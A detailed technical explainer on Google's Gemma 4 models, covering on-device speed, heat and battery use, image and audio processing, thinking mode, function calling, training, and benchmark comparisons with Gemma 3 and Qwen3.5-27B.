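Independent results for the S26 Ultra are close to Google's, but two other phones were much slower. In *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, Sha ran E2B on four expensive phones with a shorter prompt of 256 tokens. The iPhone Air generated 51 tokens per second on its graphics processor, compared with 49 for the S26 Ultra and 16 for the Vivo X300 Pro. Google's Pixel 10 Pro Fold was slowest, at 10 tokens per second with a delay of 1.65 seconds, because Google's app could use only the phone's main processor. Sha blames the software more than the chips, since the app didn't use the dedicated AI processor in any of the Android phones.

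On a mid-range phone, E4B generates text barely as fast as a person reads. In *I Ran Gemma 4 on a Mid-Range Android Phone*, Rajyaguru reports 3.4 to 3.6 tokens per second from E4B and 5 to 7 from E2B over several weeks of use on a Samsung Galaxy A35 with 8 GB of memory. Switching E4B to the graphics processor raised its speed only to about 3.8 tokens per second, drained the battery noticeably faster and eventually crashed the app. Rajyaguru concludes that memory bandwidth was the bottleneck. The small gain fits this explanation because the CPU and graphics processor share the same memory, but a weak graphics processor would also limit the gain.

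*Mastering Edge AI on Raspberry Pi with LiteRT and Gemma* (Wang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports that E2B runs at 9 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5. The small talking robot in the demonstration produced about 300 words a minute, twice the speed of normal speech, which is fast enough for a voice assistant once it starts to answer. A user who ran E2B through different software found it usable but better suited to background tasks than to live chat (*Gemma 4 on Raspberry Pi 5*, 2026).

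Nvidia publishes figures for its Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and other devices. The cheapest, the 8 GB Orin Nano, generates 21.3 tokens per second with E2B and 43.4 with the drafter, according to Jetson AI Lab's *Gemma 4 E2B*. With E4B it generates 9.5. The much larger AGX Thor generates 43.2 tokens per second with the 26B-A4B and 20.4 with the 12B. The 26B-A4B is about twice as fast even though it has more than twice as many weights, as expected if speed depends on the number of weights read per token.

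### Heat and battery

Devices can slow down as they get hot, which short benchmarks don't show. Rajyaguru's phone briefly reached 4.1 tokens per second with E4B after cooling down, about a sixth more than its sustained speed. The most detailed measurements are of other models about the size of E2B, so they are only a guide to Gemma 4.

*EnerInfer* (2026) tested a phone running Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Starting at a case temperature of 37 °C and generating continuously at full speed, the phone reached its heat limit after 40 seconds and 690 tokens. At a slower, more efficient setting, it lasted 165 seconds and generated 1,784 tokens. A short reply would finish well within either limit, but long reasoning might not.

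*Seeing at the Edge* (2026) continuously ran a model with about 2 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5. The main processor began to slow down after 14 to 17 minutes, at around 85 °C, and the writing speed eventually fell by 24%. A Jetson board in the same study stayed at or below 65 °C while using about 14 watts.

Each answer uses little energy. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) measured Qwen2.5-1.5B on a Xiaomi 17. With one common program, the main processor used about 0.12 joules per token written, so a 300-token answer would take about 36 joules, or 0.05% of a typical phone battery. The phone's AI processor read prompts about four times as fast as the main processor, for a fifth of the energy, but it wrote less than half as fast and used 0.43 joules per token written. Whether moving a model to an AI processor saves power therefore depends on the software and on how much the model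 writes.

Google claims that Gemma 4 on Android uses "up to 60% less battery" than the previous version, but hasn't published the measurements behind that figure.

### Does Gemma 4 have "near-zero latency"?

Google's launch post made this promise for phones, the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. It is a fair description of the delay before the first word when E2B runs on a top phone's graphics processor. That delay was a third of a second, which is noticeable but short, and it fell to about a tenth of a second with Sha's shorter prompt.

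The claim is wrong for the Raspberry Pi. By Google's own figures, E2B takes nearly 8 seconds to start answering a prompt of about 750 words, and E4B takes over 20. A 200-token answer is complete after about 33 seconds with E2B and almost 90 seconds with E4B. On the S26 Ultra's graphics processor, the same answers take about 4 seconds with E2B and 10 seconds with E4B.

Longer prompts also add delay on good phones. Even if the S26 Ultra sustained its full prompt-processing speed, E2B would need more than 8 seconds to process 32,000 tokens. LiteRT-LM can save the KV cache when a user leaves an app, so the model doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation later, but this doesn't help with a new document.

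### How the small models reach phones

The easiest way to try the models is AI Edge Gallery, a free Google app for Android and iPhone. Users download a model in the app and can then chat with it offline. According to The Decoder, the app requires Android 12 or iOS 17, with 6 GB of memory for E2B and 8 GB for E4B.

The app runs on LiteRT-LM, which Google also uses in Chrome, ChromeOS and the Pixel Watch. Developers can build LiteRT-LM into their own apps too. They choose the model and can support both kinds of phone, but each app needs its own copy of the weights.

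Android avoids this duplication with AICore, a system service that keeps one copy of a Google model on the phone and lets apps send it requests. The model is Gemini Nano, which was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google's Android developers' blog. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) lists two variants of Gemini Nano 4, Nano 4 Fast (based on E2B) and Nano 4 Full (based on E4B).

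Google opened a developer preview of Gemini Nano 4 Fast and Nano 4 Full in April and said the new model was "up to 4x faster than previous versions". Android Authority's *I tested Google’s upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) found a smaller gain on a Pixel 10 Pro XL. Nano 3 averaged 9.6 tokens per second, Nano 4 Fast 19.1 and Nano 4 Full 5.3. These figures are approximate because the tester estimated token counts from the length of the text, and Google was still optimising the software. Nano 4 Fast tended to write at least 50% more text than Nano 3 for the same question, so it often finished no sooner.

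The preview ran on the Pixel's TPU, Google's AI processor, which AI Edge Gallery couldn't use in Sha's test. In July, Google released a version of E2B for this processor as a 3.11 GB package. It runs on the Pixel 10 series, according to Li in *Google announces Gemma 4 optimized for the Pixel 10’s TPU*. Stegmüller notes in *Lokales KI-Modell* that the developer tools for the TPU were still in beta.

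### What had shipped by December 2026

In late August, Google's documentation for app developers listed only seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4, all of them new: the four Pixel 11 models and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* still lists the Galaxy S26 series, Samsung's main flagships of 2026, under an older version of Gemini Nano.

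It is harder to establish which features use the new model. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, connects it with Rambler, which tidies up dictated text, and Create My Widget, which was still to come in August. Both features were exclusive to the Pixel 11, although Samsung's three phones also support Nano 4. Both belong to a set of features called Gemini Intelligence. According to 9to5Google, Google requires only "Nano v3 or greater" for that set, so a phone with Gemini Intelligence isn't necessarily running a descendant of Gemma 4.

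Direct access was still in preview in November. 石井 (2026), in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*, reported that a switch for the AICore preview had appeared in the Pixel 11's developer settings, turned off by default. Previously, testers had to join a Google group and register for a beta. The preview comes with warnings that answers may be slow or inaccurate and that it could affect the phone's stability. Most people who wanted to use Gemma 4 on a phone therefore still had to download it through AI Edge Gallery or another app.

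## How do the models handle images, sound, reasoning and tools?

Before a language model can use a photo or a recording, software has to turn it into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens. Four of the five Gemma 4 models use separate networks called encoders for most of this conversion for images, and two of them, E2B and E4B, also have an encoder for sound. The 12B model has no encoders and feeds almost raw pixels and sound into its language model. This approach works well for detailed images but badly for small text in images that have been shrunk.

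### From pixels to tokens

A developer first chooses a budget, the largest number of tokens an image may take up: 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. The software then resizes the image to fit. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives the rule, in which each token covers a square of 48 × 48 pixels, or 2,304 pixels. A budget of 280 tokens therefore has room for 645,120 pixels, while a full-HD screenshot of 1920 × 1080 has 2,073,600. The software calculates

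scale = √(645,120 ÷ 2,073,600) = 0.558

which would make the image about 1071 × 602 pixels. It rounds each side down to a multiple of 48 and gets 1056 × 576, or 22 × 12 squares. The screenshot becomes 264 tokens and leaves 16 of the budget unused. Rounding also flattens the picture by about 3%.

The resized image then goes through four steps:

1. The software cuts it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 66 × 36 = 2,376 patches.
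2. The vision encoder processes the patches. It is a Transformer like the language model, but each patch can draw on all the others, whereas a text token draws only on earlier ones. The encoder also takes into account each patch's row and column.
3. The software merges the results in blocks of 3 × 3 patches, which leaves 264 lists of numbers.
4. A small set of weights, the connector, converts each list to the length the language model uses. The image tokens then take their place among the text tokens.

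E2B and E4B have a vision encoder with 16 layers and 150 million parameters. The encoder in the 26B-A4B and 31B has 27 layers and 550 million parameters. For phones, Google reduced the small encoder to 8-bit precision, which cut its memory use from 400 to 200 MB.

The same rule gives these results for the screenshot at each budget. The last column shows what happens to a letter that was 20 pixels tall.

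| Budget | Resized image | Tokens used | Height of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 528 × 288 | 66 | 5 pixels |
| 140 | 720 × 384 | 120 | 7 pixels |
| 280 | 1056 × 576 | 264 | 11 pixels |
| 560 | 1488 × 816 | 527 | 15 pixels |
| 1,120 | 2112 × 1200 | 1,100 | 22 pixels |

### What a smaller budget costs

The Gemma Team ran five image benchmarks at budgets of 1,120 and 280 tokens, with thinking mode on. MMMU Pro has university-level questions with pictures, MATH-Vision has mathematics problems with diagrams, and MedXPertQA MM has medical questions with images. InfographicVQA has questions about charts and posters full of text. In OmniDocBench, the model converts document pages into text. The score measures how much the result differs from the correct version, so lower is better. Each cell gives the score at 1,120 tokens, then at 280.

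| Test | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro | 76.9 / 75.8 | 73.8 / 73.2 | 69.1 / 67.7 | 52.6 / 51.4 | 44.2 / 43.2 |
| MATH-Vision | 85.6 / 83.4 | 82.4 / 80.3 | 79.7 / 76.7 | 59.5 / 59.2 | 52.4 / 53.0 |
| MedXPertQA MM | 61.3 / 60.7 | 58.1 / 55.7 | 48.7 / 47.4 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 23.5 / 22.5 |
| InfographicVQA | 92.0 / 82.8 | 89.3 / 77.8 | 88.4 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 54.8 | 63.9 / 44.6 |
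| OmniDocBench (lower is better) | 0.131 / 0.201 | 0.149 / 0.269 | 0.164 / 0.408 | 0.181 / 0.307 | 0.290 / 0.496 |

On the first three tests, using a quarter of the tokens lowers scores by at most three points. The questions are hard, but they evidently don't depend much on fine detail in the pictures. On the two reading tests, every model does much worse with fewer tokens. The 31B model's error rate on InfographicVQA more than doubles, from 8% to 17%, and the 12B model's rises from under 12% to over 41%.

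Gemma 3 27B scored 49.7 on MMMU Pro, 46.0 on MATH-Vision, 70.6 on InfographicVQA and 0.365 on OmniDocBench. Even Gemma 4 E4B roughly matches or beats it at the high budget, but the comparison favours Gemma 4 because Gemma 3 answered without thinking.

Google DeepMind recommends low token budgets for classifying images, writing captions and analysing video, and high ones for documents and small print. The model card lists a maximum video length of 60 seconds at one frame per second. At 70 tokens per frame, a full minute uses up to 4,200 tokens, but at 1,120 it uses up to 67,200, more than half of E2B's context window. Google DeepMind also recommends putting images before the text of a prompt and sound after it.

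### Sound in E2B and E4B

A digital recording is a series of measurements of a sound wave, and Gemma 4 uses 16,000 per second. For E2B and E4B, the software first converts these measurements into the strength of the sound in different frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing distinguishes them. The audio encoder, which has 305 million parameters, compresses the result with two small layers and then processes it with twelve larger ones. The larger layers combine attention with convolution, a calculation that picks up patterns in neighbouring moments of sound. The encoder produces 25 tokens per second of sound.

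*How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) examines the copy of the encoder that Google ships with EmbeddingGemma 2. The encoder's attention works in chunks of 12 tokens, or 480 milliseconds, and no token can draw on sound after the end of its own chunk. If a word in a later chunk clarifies an earlier one, the language model has to make the connection.

Google reduced the audio encoder from 680 million parameters in Gemma 3n to 305 million, and its file from 390 to 87 MB. About half of the reduction in file size comes from having fewer parameters, and the rest from storing each one in fewer bits. However, the language model now has to process four times as many tokens for each second of sound, 25 instead of 6.25, according to Google's *Audio understanding*.

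The new models are nevertheless better at translating speech. The table gives the Gemma Team's results on CoVoST, which tests how well a model translates foreign speech into written English. The BLEU score measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The averages without Chinese can be calculated from the other rows.

| Spoken language | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B |
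|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 17.7 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| German | 36.5 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| French | 35.7 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Spanish | 39.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Italian | 38.5 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| Russian | 39.2 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Chinese | 13.9 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 21.9 | – |
| Average | 31.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 38.2 | – |
| Average without Chinese | 34.6 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 41.5 |

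Gemma 4's E2B translates slightly better than Gemma 3n's E4B did. On FLEURS, a transcription test in twelve languages, the Gemma Team reports a relative improvement of 17% for E2B and 12% for E4B. According to the model card, their error rates are about 9% and 8%. Google also changed the language model and quadrupled the number of tokens per second of audio, so these gains don't prove that the smaller encoder is better.

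The model card gives CoVoST averages of 33.5 for E2B and 35.5 for E4B, which are lower than those in the technical report. Google doesn't explain the difference. For the report, the models transcribed each recording before translating it, so the card's scores may come from a different prompt.

Google's documentation limits a clip to 30 seconds, or 750 tokens, but a prompt can contain several clips. In one demonstration, Google gave the 12B model about five minutes of a conference talk, as sound and one frame per second. That is well beyond the stated maximum for video, so that maximum isn't a hard limit. However, a single demonstration doesn't show how reliable the model is at that length.

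### The 12B model without encoders

The 12B model divides an image directly into squares of 48 × 48 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a square consists of 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers. One multiplication by a set of weights turns these into the 3,840 numbers that the language model takes as input. According to Grootendorst's *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, the model has one table for horizontal positions and one for vertical positions, each with 1,120 entries. The software records where a square belongs by adding the two matching entries to the square's numbers.

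Google puts the size of this component at 35 million parameters, and the parts do add up:

- Pixel weights: 6,912 × 3,840 = 26.5 million
- Position tables: 2 × 1,120 × 3,840 = 8.6 million

Sound is even simpler to handle. Each 40 milliseconds of sound contains 640 measurements, which another multiplication turns into 3,840 numbers. Sound needs no position table because it arrives in order, like text.

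Google gives two reasons for removing the encoders. The language model has to wait for them, which delays the answer, and they split up the memory. A 550-million-parameter vision encoder and a 305-million-parameter audio encoder would add only about 1.7 GB to the 12B model's 24 GB at 16 bits. The saving in computation is proportionally larger. For the screenshot at a budget of 280, a 550M encoder would apply its weights to all 2,376 patches, which takes about 1.3 trillion multiplications. The 12B's language model needs about 2.9 trillion for the 264 tokens. Leaving out the encoder therefore saves roughly 30% of the work of reading the image, not counting attention computation.

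Fine-tuning also becomes simpler. As Grootendorst points out, developers usually train only the language model and leave the encoders unchanged, but in the 12B model they can train everything together.

The design lowers scores only slightly at the high image budget. The 12B scores within a point of the 26B-A4B on InfographicVQA and well above E4B on four of the five tests. At 280 tokens, its scores on both reading tests drop far more than any other model's, and it falls behind E4B on OmniDocBench. This is probably because the 12B compresses each large square in a single step, without information from the squares around it, whereas an encoder compares 2,376 small patches with one another before merging them. Several letters can fit into one square, and the language model may not be able to recover them. The highest budget is therefore the best choice for reading documents with the 12B.

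The evidence is mixed on whether the 12B handles speech better than the smaller models. On the six CoVoST languages it shares with E4B, it is only half a point better, although its language model is more than twice as large. Google reports an error rate of 6.9% for the 12B on FLEURS, but that figure leaves out Chinese and so isn't directly comparable with E4B's 8%. In an independent test by James Ding on GigaSpeech, a large collection of English recordings, the 12B got 23.9% of words wrong, against 11.8% for E2B and 11.1% for E4B.

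*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) cites Ding's figures and offers a partial explanation. The researchers asked whether the 12B had built its own encoders during training. First, they gave it 1,000 speech recordings and changed the text and picture accompanying each one. In the first 12 of the 48 layers, these changes hardly affected the model's representation of the sound, as if a separate network were processing it. In later layers, the text and picture had more and more influence.

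The next test used 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a recording. Text, image and sound passed through the early layers separately, were joined at a chosen layer, and went through the remaining layers together. Accuracy stayed near the normal 40% when they were joined at any point up to about layer 12, but fell to 25%, no better than guessing, when they were joined much later.

The early layers also process speech in an order similar to that of ordinary speech encoders. By layer 3, the model has turned the raw wave into something very close to the frequency information that E2B's encoder receives as input. Speech sounds are clearest at layer 8 and words at layer 9, and the meaning of whole sentences builds up from layer 10. Used as an encoder, these layers were about as good as established speech encoders at recognising speakers or emotions, but worse at transcription.

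The 12B is "encoder-free" in the sense that it has no separate encoders, but its first 12 layers, with 2.73 billion parameters, do much the same job. Those layers also process text. For sound alone, Harwath and colleagues trained a network about 7% of their size to imitate them, and it kept most of their performance. Google hasn't published a comparison with a 12B model that has encoders and was trained on the same data, which would be needed to tell whether the design is better overall.

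### Thinking mode

Thinking mode makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A developer turns it on by putting a special token in the system instruction at the start of a conversation. The model then writes its reasoning between two markers, followed by its answer. Chat programs usually hide the reasoning.

The thoughts consist of ordinary tokens, so they delay the answer. At E2B's 8 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5, 400 tokens of thought would add 50 seconds. Officially, thinking is either on or off, but Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* reports that a plain request to think less cut the number of thinking tokens by about 20%.

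The 26B-A4B and 31B models sometimes generate thoughts even when thinking is turned off. Developers can discourage this by adding an empty thought section to the prompt. Google recommends doing the same when fine-tuning the larger models on examples without reasoning.

Programs must also delete old thoughts before sending the user's next message, because Google didn't train the models on conversations that include them. This saves space in the context window, but in a long task the model can lose the reasoning behind its earlier decisions and repeat the same steps. Google suggests summarising the thoughts and putting the summary back into the context as normal text.

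### Function calling

Gemma 4 can't look up the weather or run code by itself. With function calling, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the program around it decides whether to carry the request out. In an example by Google that loads E2B, someone in Seoul wants to know whether it is a good time for a run:

1. The program puts the thinking marker in the system instruction, along with a description of a function called get_current_weather and its inputs, a place and an optional temperature unit. It adds the user's question.
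2. The model writes its thoughts. It notes that the answer depends on the weather, that the function can supply this, and that it can leave out the unit.
3. The model writes call:get_current_weather{location:Seoul} between two markers and stops.
4. The program extracts the function's name and the place, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as response:get_current_weather{temperature:15,weather:sunny}, again between markers.
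5. The model reads the longer text and writes that it is 15 degrees and sunny in Seoul, which sounds like great weather for running.

Other markers, left out above, surround the words "Seoul" and "sunny". They work like quotation marks, but ordinary text never contains them, so the program can read a value correctly even if it includes a comma or bracket.

Gemma 4 writes tool calls in its own format, while many programs are built to read JSON, a common standard for structured data. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, includes a component specifically for reading Gemma 4's calls. Software without one may treat a call as part of the answer.

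The program is also responsible for safety and accuracy. The weather function in Google's example is a dummy that returns 15 degrees and sunshine for every city, which the model cannot detect. The sample code also runs whatever function the model names. Google warns developers against doing this in a real product and tells them to use a list of permitted functions instead.

During a series of tool calls, the program must keep the model's thoughts so that the model can still use its plan when a result arrives. Google says thinking makes tool calls significantly more accurate, but its guide includes no figures.

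### What Google disclosed about training

The training data includes web documents, code, mathematical text, images and audio. It ends in January 2025, 15 months before Gemma 4's release, so the models depend on the prompt or a function to supply any later information.

Besides the filters for benchmark questions and recited text, Google screened the data for quality and removed child sexual abuse material at several stages. It also used automated tools to remove certain personal information.

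During pre-training, Google kept the vision and audio encoders fixed and trained only the language models. But the 12B learned to process images and sound from scratch. It also ran on a different chip from the rest of the family, according to the latest version of the technical report.

| Model | Google chip | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | TPU v6e | 4,096 |
| E4B | TPU v6e | 6,144 |
| 12B | TPU v4 | 12,288 |
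| 26B-A4B | TPU v6e | 6,144 |
| 31B | TPU v6e | 10,240 |

The 12B used the most chips, but they were TPU v4s, which are older and much slower, so it may not have taken the most computation. Google doesn't say how long each run lasted, so the training costs can't be worked out from the table. The 31B model's chips formed 40 groups of 256, which worked on different data at the same time and combined their results over the data-centre network.

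Gemma 4's post-training differs from Gemma 3's mainly in adding a thinking mode, but the Gemma Team doesn't explain how it taught the models to reason. The team filtered the training data to remove duplicates, toxic answers and examples in which a model misidentified itself. It also added examples that encourage a model to base its answers on the text it is given, which improved factual accuracy without lowering other scores.

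## How capable are the models on benchmarks?

Gemma 4 31B scores about as well as Qwen3.5-27B, Alibaba's model of similar size, on hard questions in science, mathematics and programming. It does worse on many long tasks that involve tools, and it tends to guess when it doesn't know a fact. Google and independent testers both found a very large improvement over Gemma 3, partly due to thinking mode.

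### Google's scores

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists results for all five sizes and for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model of the previous generation. The table shows some of these results as percentages.

| Test | The model's task | 31B | 26B-A4B | 12B | E4B | E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, mostly with ten options | 85.2 | 82.6 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
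| AIME 2026 | Solve 30 problems from a US mathematics competition for school pupils | 89.2 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 20.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 84.3 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 58.6 | 43.4 | 42.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Write programs that solve competition problems | 80.0 | 77.1 | 72.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 29.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions written by experts | 19.5 | 8.7 | 5.2 | – | – | – |
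| Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete long tasks by typing commands on a computer | 36.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Tau2, airline | Change a simulated customer's bookings within the company's rules | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| Tau2, retail | Handle a simulated customer's orders and returns | 86.4 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 67.1 | 34.6 | 6.6 |
| Tau2, telecom | Help a simulated customer to fix a fault on their phone | 69.3 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 3.1 |

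The 26B-A4B uses about an eighth as many weights per token as the 31B but scores within three points of it on the first four tests. The gap is much wider on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard. On Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates people and models on one scale, the 31B reaches 2150 and the 26B-A4B 1718, which is also a wide gap. Among the smaller models, the biggest drop is from the 12B to the E4B, which scores 35 points lower on AIME.

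Google has published conflicting Tau2 scores for the two smallest models. Its product page lists retail scores of 57.5 for E4B and 29.4 for E2B, about ten and five points lower than in the technical report. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists averages over the three tasks of 42.2 for E4B and 24.5 for E2B, while the scores in the report average 45.8 and 28.4. Google doesn't explain the differences. The product page also mislabels the MMLU-Pro scores as MMMLU, which is a separate test of knowledge in many languages.

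### The gain over Gemma 3

The 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, yet it doubles the older model's score on GPQA Diamond and more than quadruples it on AIME. But Gemma 4 was tested in thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks. Thinking mode helps most in mathematics and programming, where a model can work in steps and correct its mistakes. It helps less when the model lacks a needed fact. The scores fit this pattern, with a gain of 68 points on AIME and 18 on MMLU-Pro.

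Raschka suspects that data and training methods account for much of the gain. Measuring each cause separately would require ablations, which are experiments that train versions of a model with one feature changed at a time. Raschka notes that Google has released none that would let anyone assign a percentage to each cause.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, combines the results into an Intelligence Index, on which Gemma 3 27B scored 10. According to its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored 39 with thinking and 32 without, so 22 points of its 29-point gain over Gemma 3 27B remain when thinking is off. Reasoning may account for more than the other seven points, because training a model to reason can also improve the answers it gives without separate thoughts, and a model can work through a problem in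 the answer itself.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, compares several pre-trained models before any instruction tuning. The 26B-A4B came last of five models on all ten tests. It scored 47.5 on MMLU-Pro, 15 points below the pre-trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Alibaba's closest equivalent. The gap is less than three points for the finished models, with Google reporting 82.6 and Alibaba 85.3.

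This suggests that much of the 26B-A4B's strength comes from post-training and thinking, which supports the part of Raschka's guess about training methods. However, Poolside is a competitor, and pre-trained models' scores can depend heavily on the prompt. On one programming test, Poolside had to add two spaces to the end of Gemma's prompts to avoid a large drop in its score.

### Does E2B match Gemma 3 27B?

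Google says in the technical report that E2B "roughly matches Gemma 3 27B performance with 10x less parameters". The factor of ten is based on E2B's effective parameter count. By total parameters, E2B is about five times smaller.

The report's main results table has scores for both models in 15 rows. The table below sorts those rows by how many points E2B leads or trails.

| Result | Tests |
|---|---|
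| E2B ahead (10) | Tau2 retail +28.0, AIME 2026 +16.7, Tau2 telecom +16.6, LiveCodeBench +14.9, IFBench +6.0, MRCR +5.6, IFEval +4.2, BIG-Bench Extra Hard +2.6, GPQA Diamond +1.0, Codeforces +523 rating points |
| Equal (1) | SciCode |
| E2B behind (4) | Terminal-Bench Hard −1.0, MMMLU −3.3, MMLU-Pro −7.6, Tau2 airline −8.0 |

IFBench and IFEval test whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. BIG-Bench Extra Hard contains reasoning puzzles, and SciCode contains programming problems from scientific research.

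If anything, Google's statement understates E2B's performance on tasks that reward step-by-step work. But E2B stores less knowledge than the older model, as its lower scores on MMLU-Pro and MMMLU show. Both results are what one would expect from a much smaller model that can reason before answering.

The claim is harder to defend with thinking off. In the Gemma Team's long-context tests without thinking, E2B beat Gemma 3 27B on two of the six results available for both and lost on the other four, some by a wide margin. The comparison could come out differently on short questions. Artificial Analysis gave E2B an index score of 15 with thinking on, five points more than Gemma 3 27B.

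### Long tasks, phone faults and facts

Command-line work is difficult for all the models because one mistake can ruin a long task. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 50-step task with a probability of

0.98⁵⁰ = 36%.

At 96% per step, the probability falls to 13%. The two probabilities happen to be close to the 31B's and 26B-A4B's scores on Terminal-Bench Hard. The calculation is only an illustration, because real models can recover from some errors, but it shows how two models with similar scores on single questions can have very different scores on long tasks.

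The 31B scores 0% on some newer tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*, a page of current results, lists 43.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 0% on version 4.1. It also lists 0% on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a set of software engineering tasks in open-source projects.

The 26B-A4B handles retail customers almost as well as the 31B, but its score halves on the telecom task. In that task, the customer can also act, for example by changing a setting on the phone, so the model has to give instructions and keep track of changes it didn't make. The 12B beats the 26B-A4B on both this task and Terminal-Bench Hard, even though it has less than half as many weights in total. This may be because it uses three times as many weights for each token, but the two models differ in other ways too. Google's telecom score of 69.3% for the 31B may be too high, since Artificial Analysis measured 59.9%.

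On Humanity's Last Exam, the 31B answers about a fifth of the questions correctly and the 26B-A4B fewer than a tenth. With a search engine, they score 26.5% and 17.2%, so missing knowledge explains some of the failures.

Artificial Analysis tests recall more directly with AA-Omniscience. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing if it declines, and scores range from −100 to 100. In April, the 31B scored −45 and the 26B-A4B −48, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored −10 at its low and medium reasoning settings. E4B scored −20 and E2B −24. The small models are unlikely to answer more questions correctly than the large ones, so they presumably score higher because they decline more often.

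In later results, the 31B model answered 19.9% of the questions correctly. It declined only about one in seven of the rest and answered the others wrongly, which is roughly 68% of all questions. Someone who needs reliable facts from the model should therefore give it the relevant documents or connect it to a search tool.

### Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B

The next table compares the two models, first on each maker's own figures and then on Artificial Analysis's April results. Most of Alibaba's figures come from its model card on Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5 27B*. Its AIME and LiveCodeBench scores come from a comparison Alibaba Cloud published in April. All scores are with thinking on.

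| Test | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | Gemma 4 31B (Artificial Analysis) | Qwen3.5-27B (Artificial Analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.2 | 86.1 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 89.2 | 92.6 | – | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.0 | 80.7 | – | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 85.5 | 86 | 86 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 24.3 | 23 | 22 |
| IFBench | 76.0 | 76.5 | 76 | 76 |
| SciCode | 43.0 | – | 43 | 40 |
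| Terminal-Bench Hard | 36.0 | – | 36 | 33 |

Qwen scores higher than Gemma on all six tests in the table that both companies report, according to the companies' own figures. Most of the margins are tiny, and the largest, on Humanity's Last Exam, disappears when one evaluator tests both models. Gemma scores higher in the companies' figures on two tests outside the table, IFEval (98.9 to 95.0) and the image test MMMU Pro (76.9 to 75.0). Google's scores on the last three tests in the table are whole numbers that match Artificial Analysis's, so Google may have taken them from there.

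Qwen3.5-27B still has the higher index score, 42 to Gemma's 39. Artificial Analysis attributes the gap mainly to Gemma's weaker performance as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools. The two scores match those of GPT-5 at its medium and low settings, respectively. Qwen also did better in a later test of reasoning over long documents, scoring 78% in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning) vs. Qwen3.5 27B (Reasoning)*, against 69.7% for Gemma.

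Alibaba reports a much bigger gap on agent tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair code in response to real bug reports, it lists 75.0 for Qwen3.5-27B, 52.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 17.4 for the 26B-A4B. On WideSearch, where models collect information from the web, Qwen leads the 31B by 66.4 to 35.2. But Gemma is slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 42.9 to 41.6, and clearly ahead on Alibaba's own test of building web pages. Those two results are fairly convincing because Alibaba has no interest in favouring Gemma.

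The SWE-bench result is less reliable. Alibaba ran the benchmark with an internal scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns their results. If the scaffold parses Gemma 4's tool-call format incorrectly, it could lower the model's score. The 26B-A4B's 17.4 looks suspiciously low beside its 34.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although Alibaba reports no fault.

Poolside also lists 52.0 for the 31B, but this doesn't confirm the result because it copied the number from Alibaba, whose published scores for the model were the highest it could find. Many of Alibaba's other Gemma figures, including those for MMLU-Pro, GPQA and AIME, are identical to Google's and add no independent evidence either.

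### Tokens per answer

The 31B reaches its scores with relatively short reasoning. The table shows the total number of tokens four models generated during the Artificial Analysis test in April. All four were given the same questions and tasks, so the ratios between their totals also apply to the average answer.

| Model | Thinking | Index score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 39 | 39 million |
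| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 32 | 7.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 42 | 98 million |
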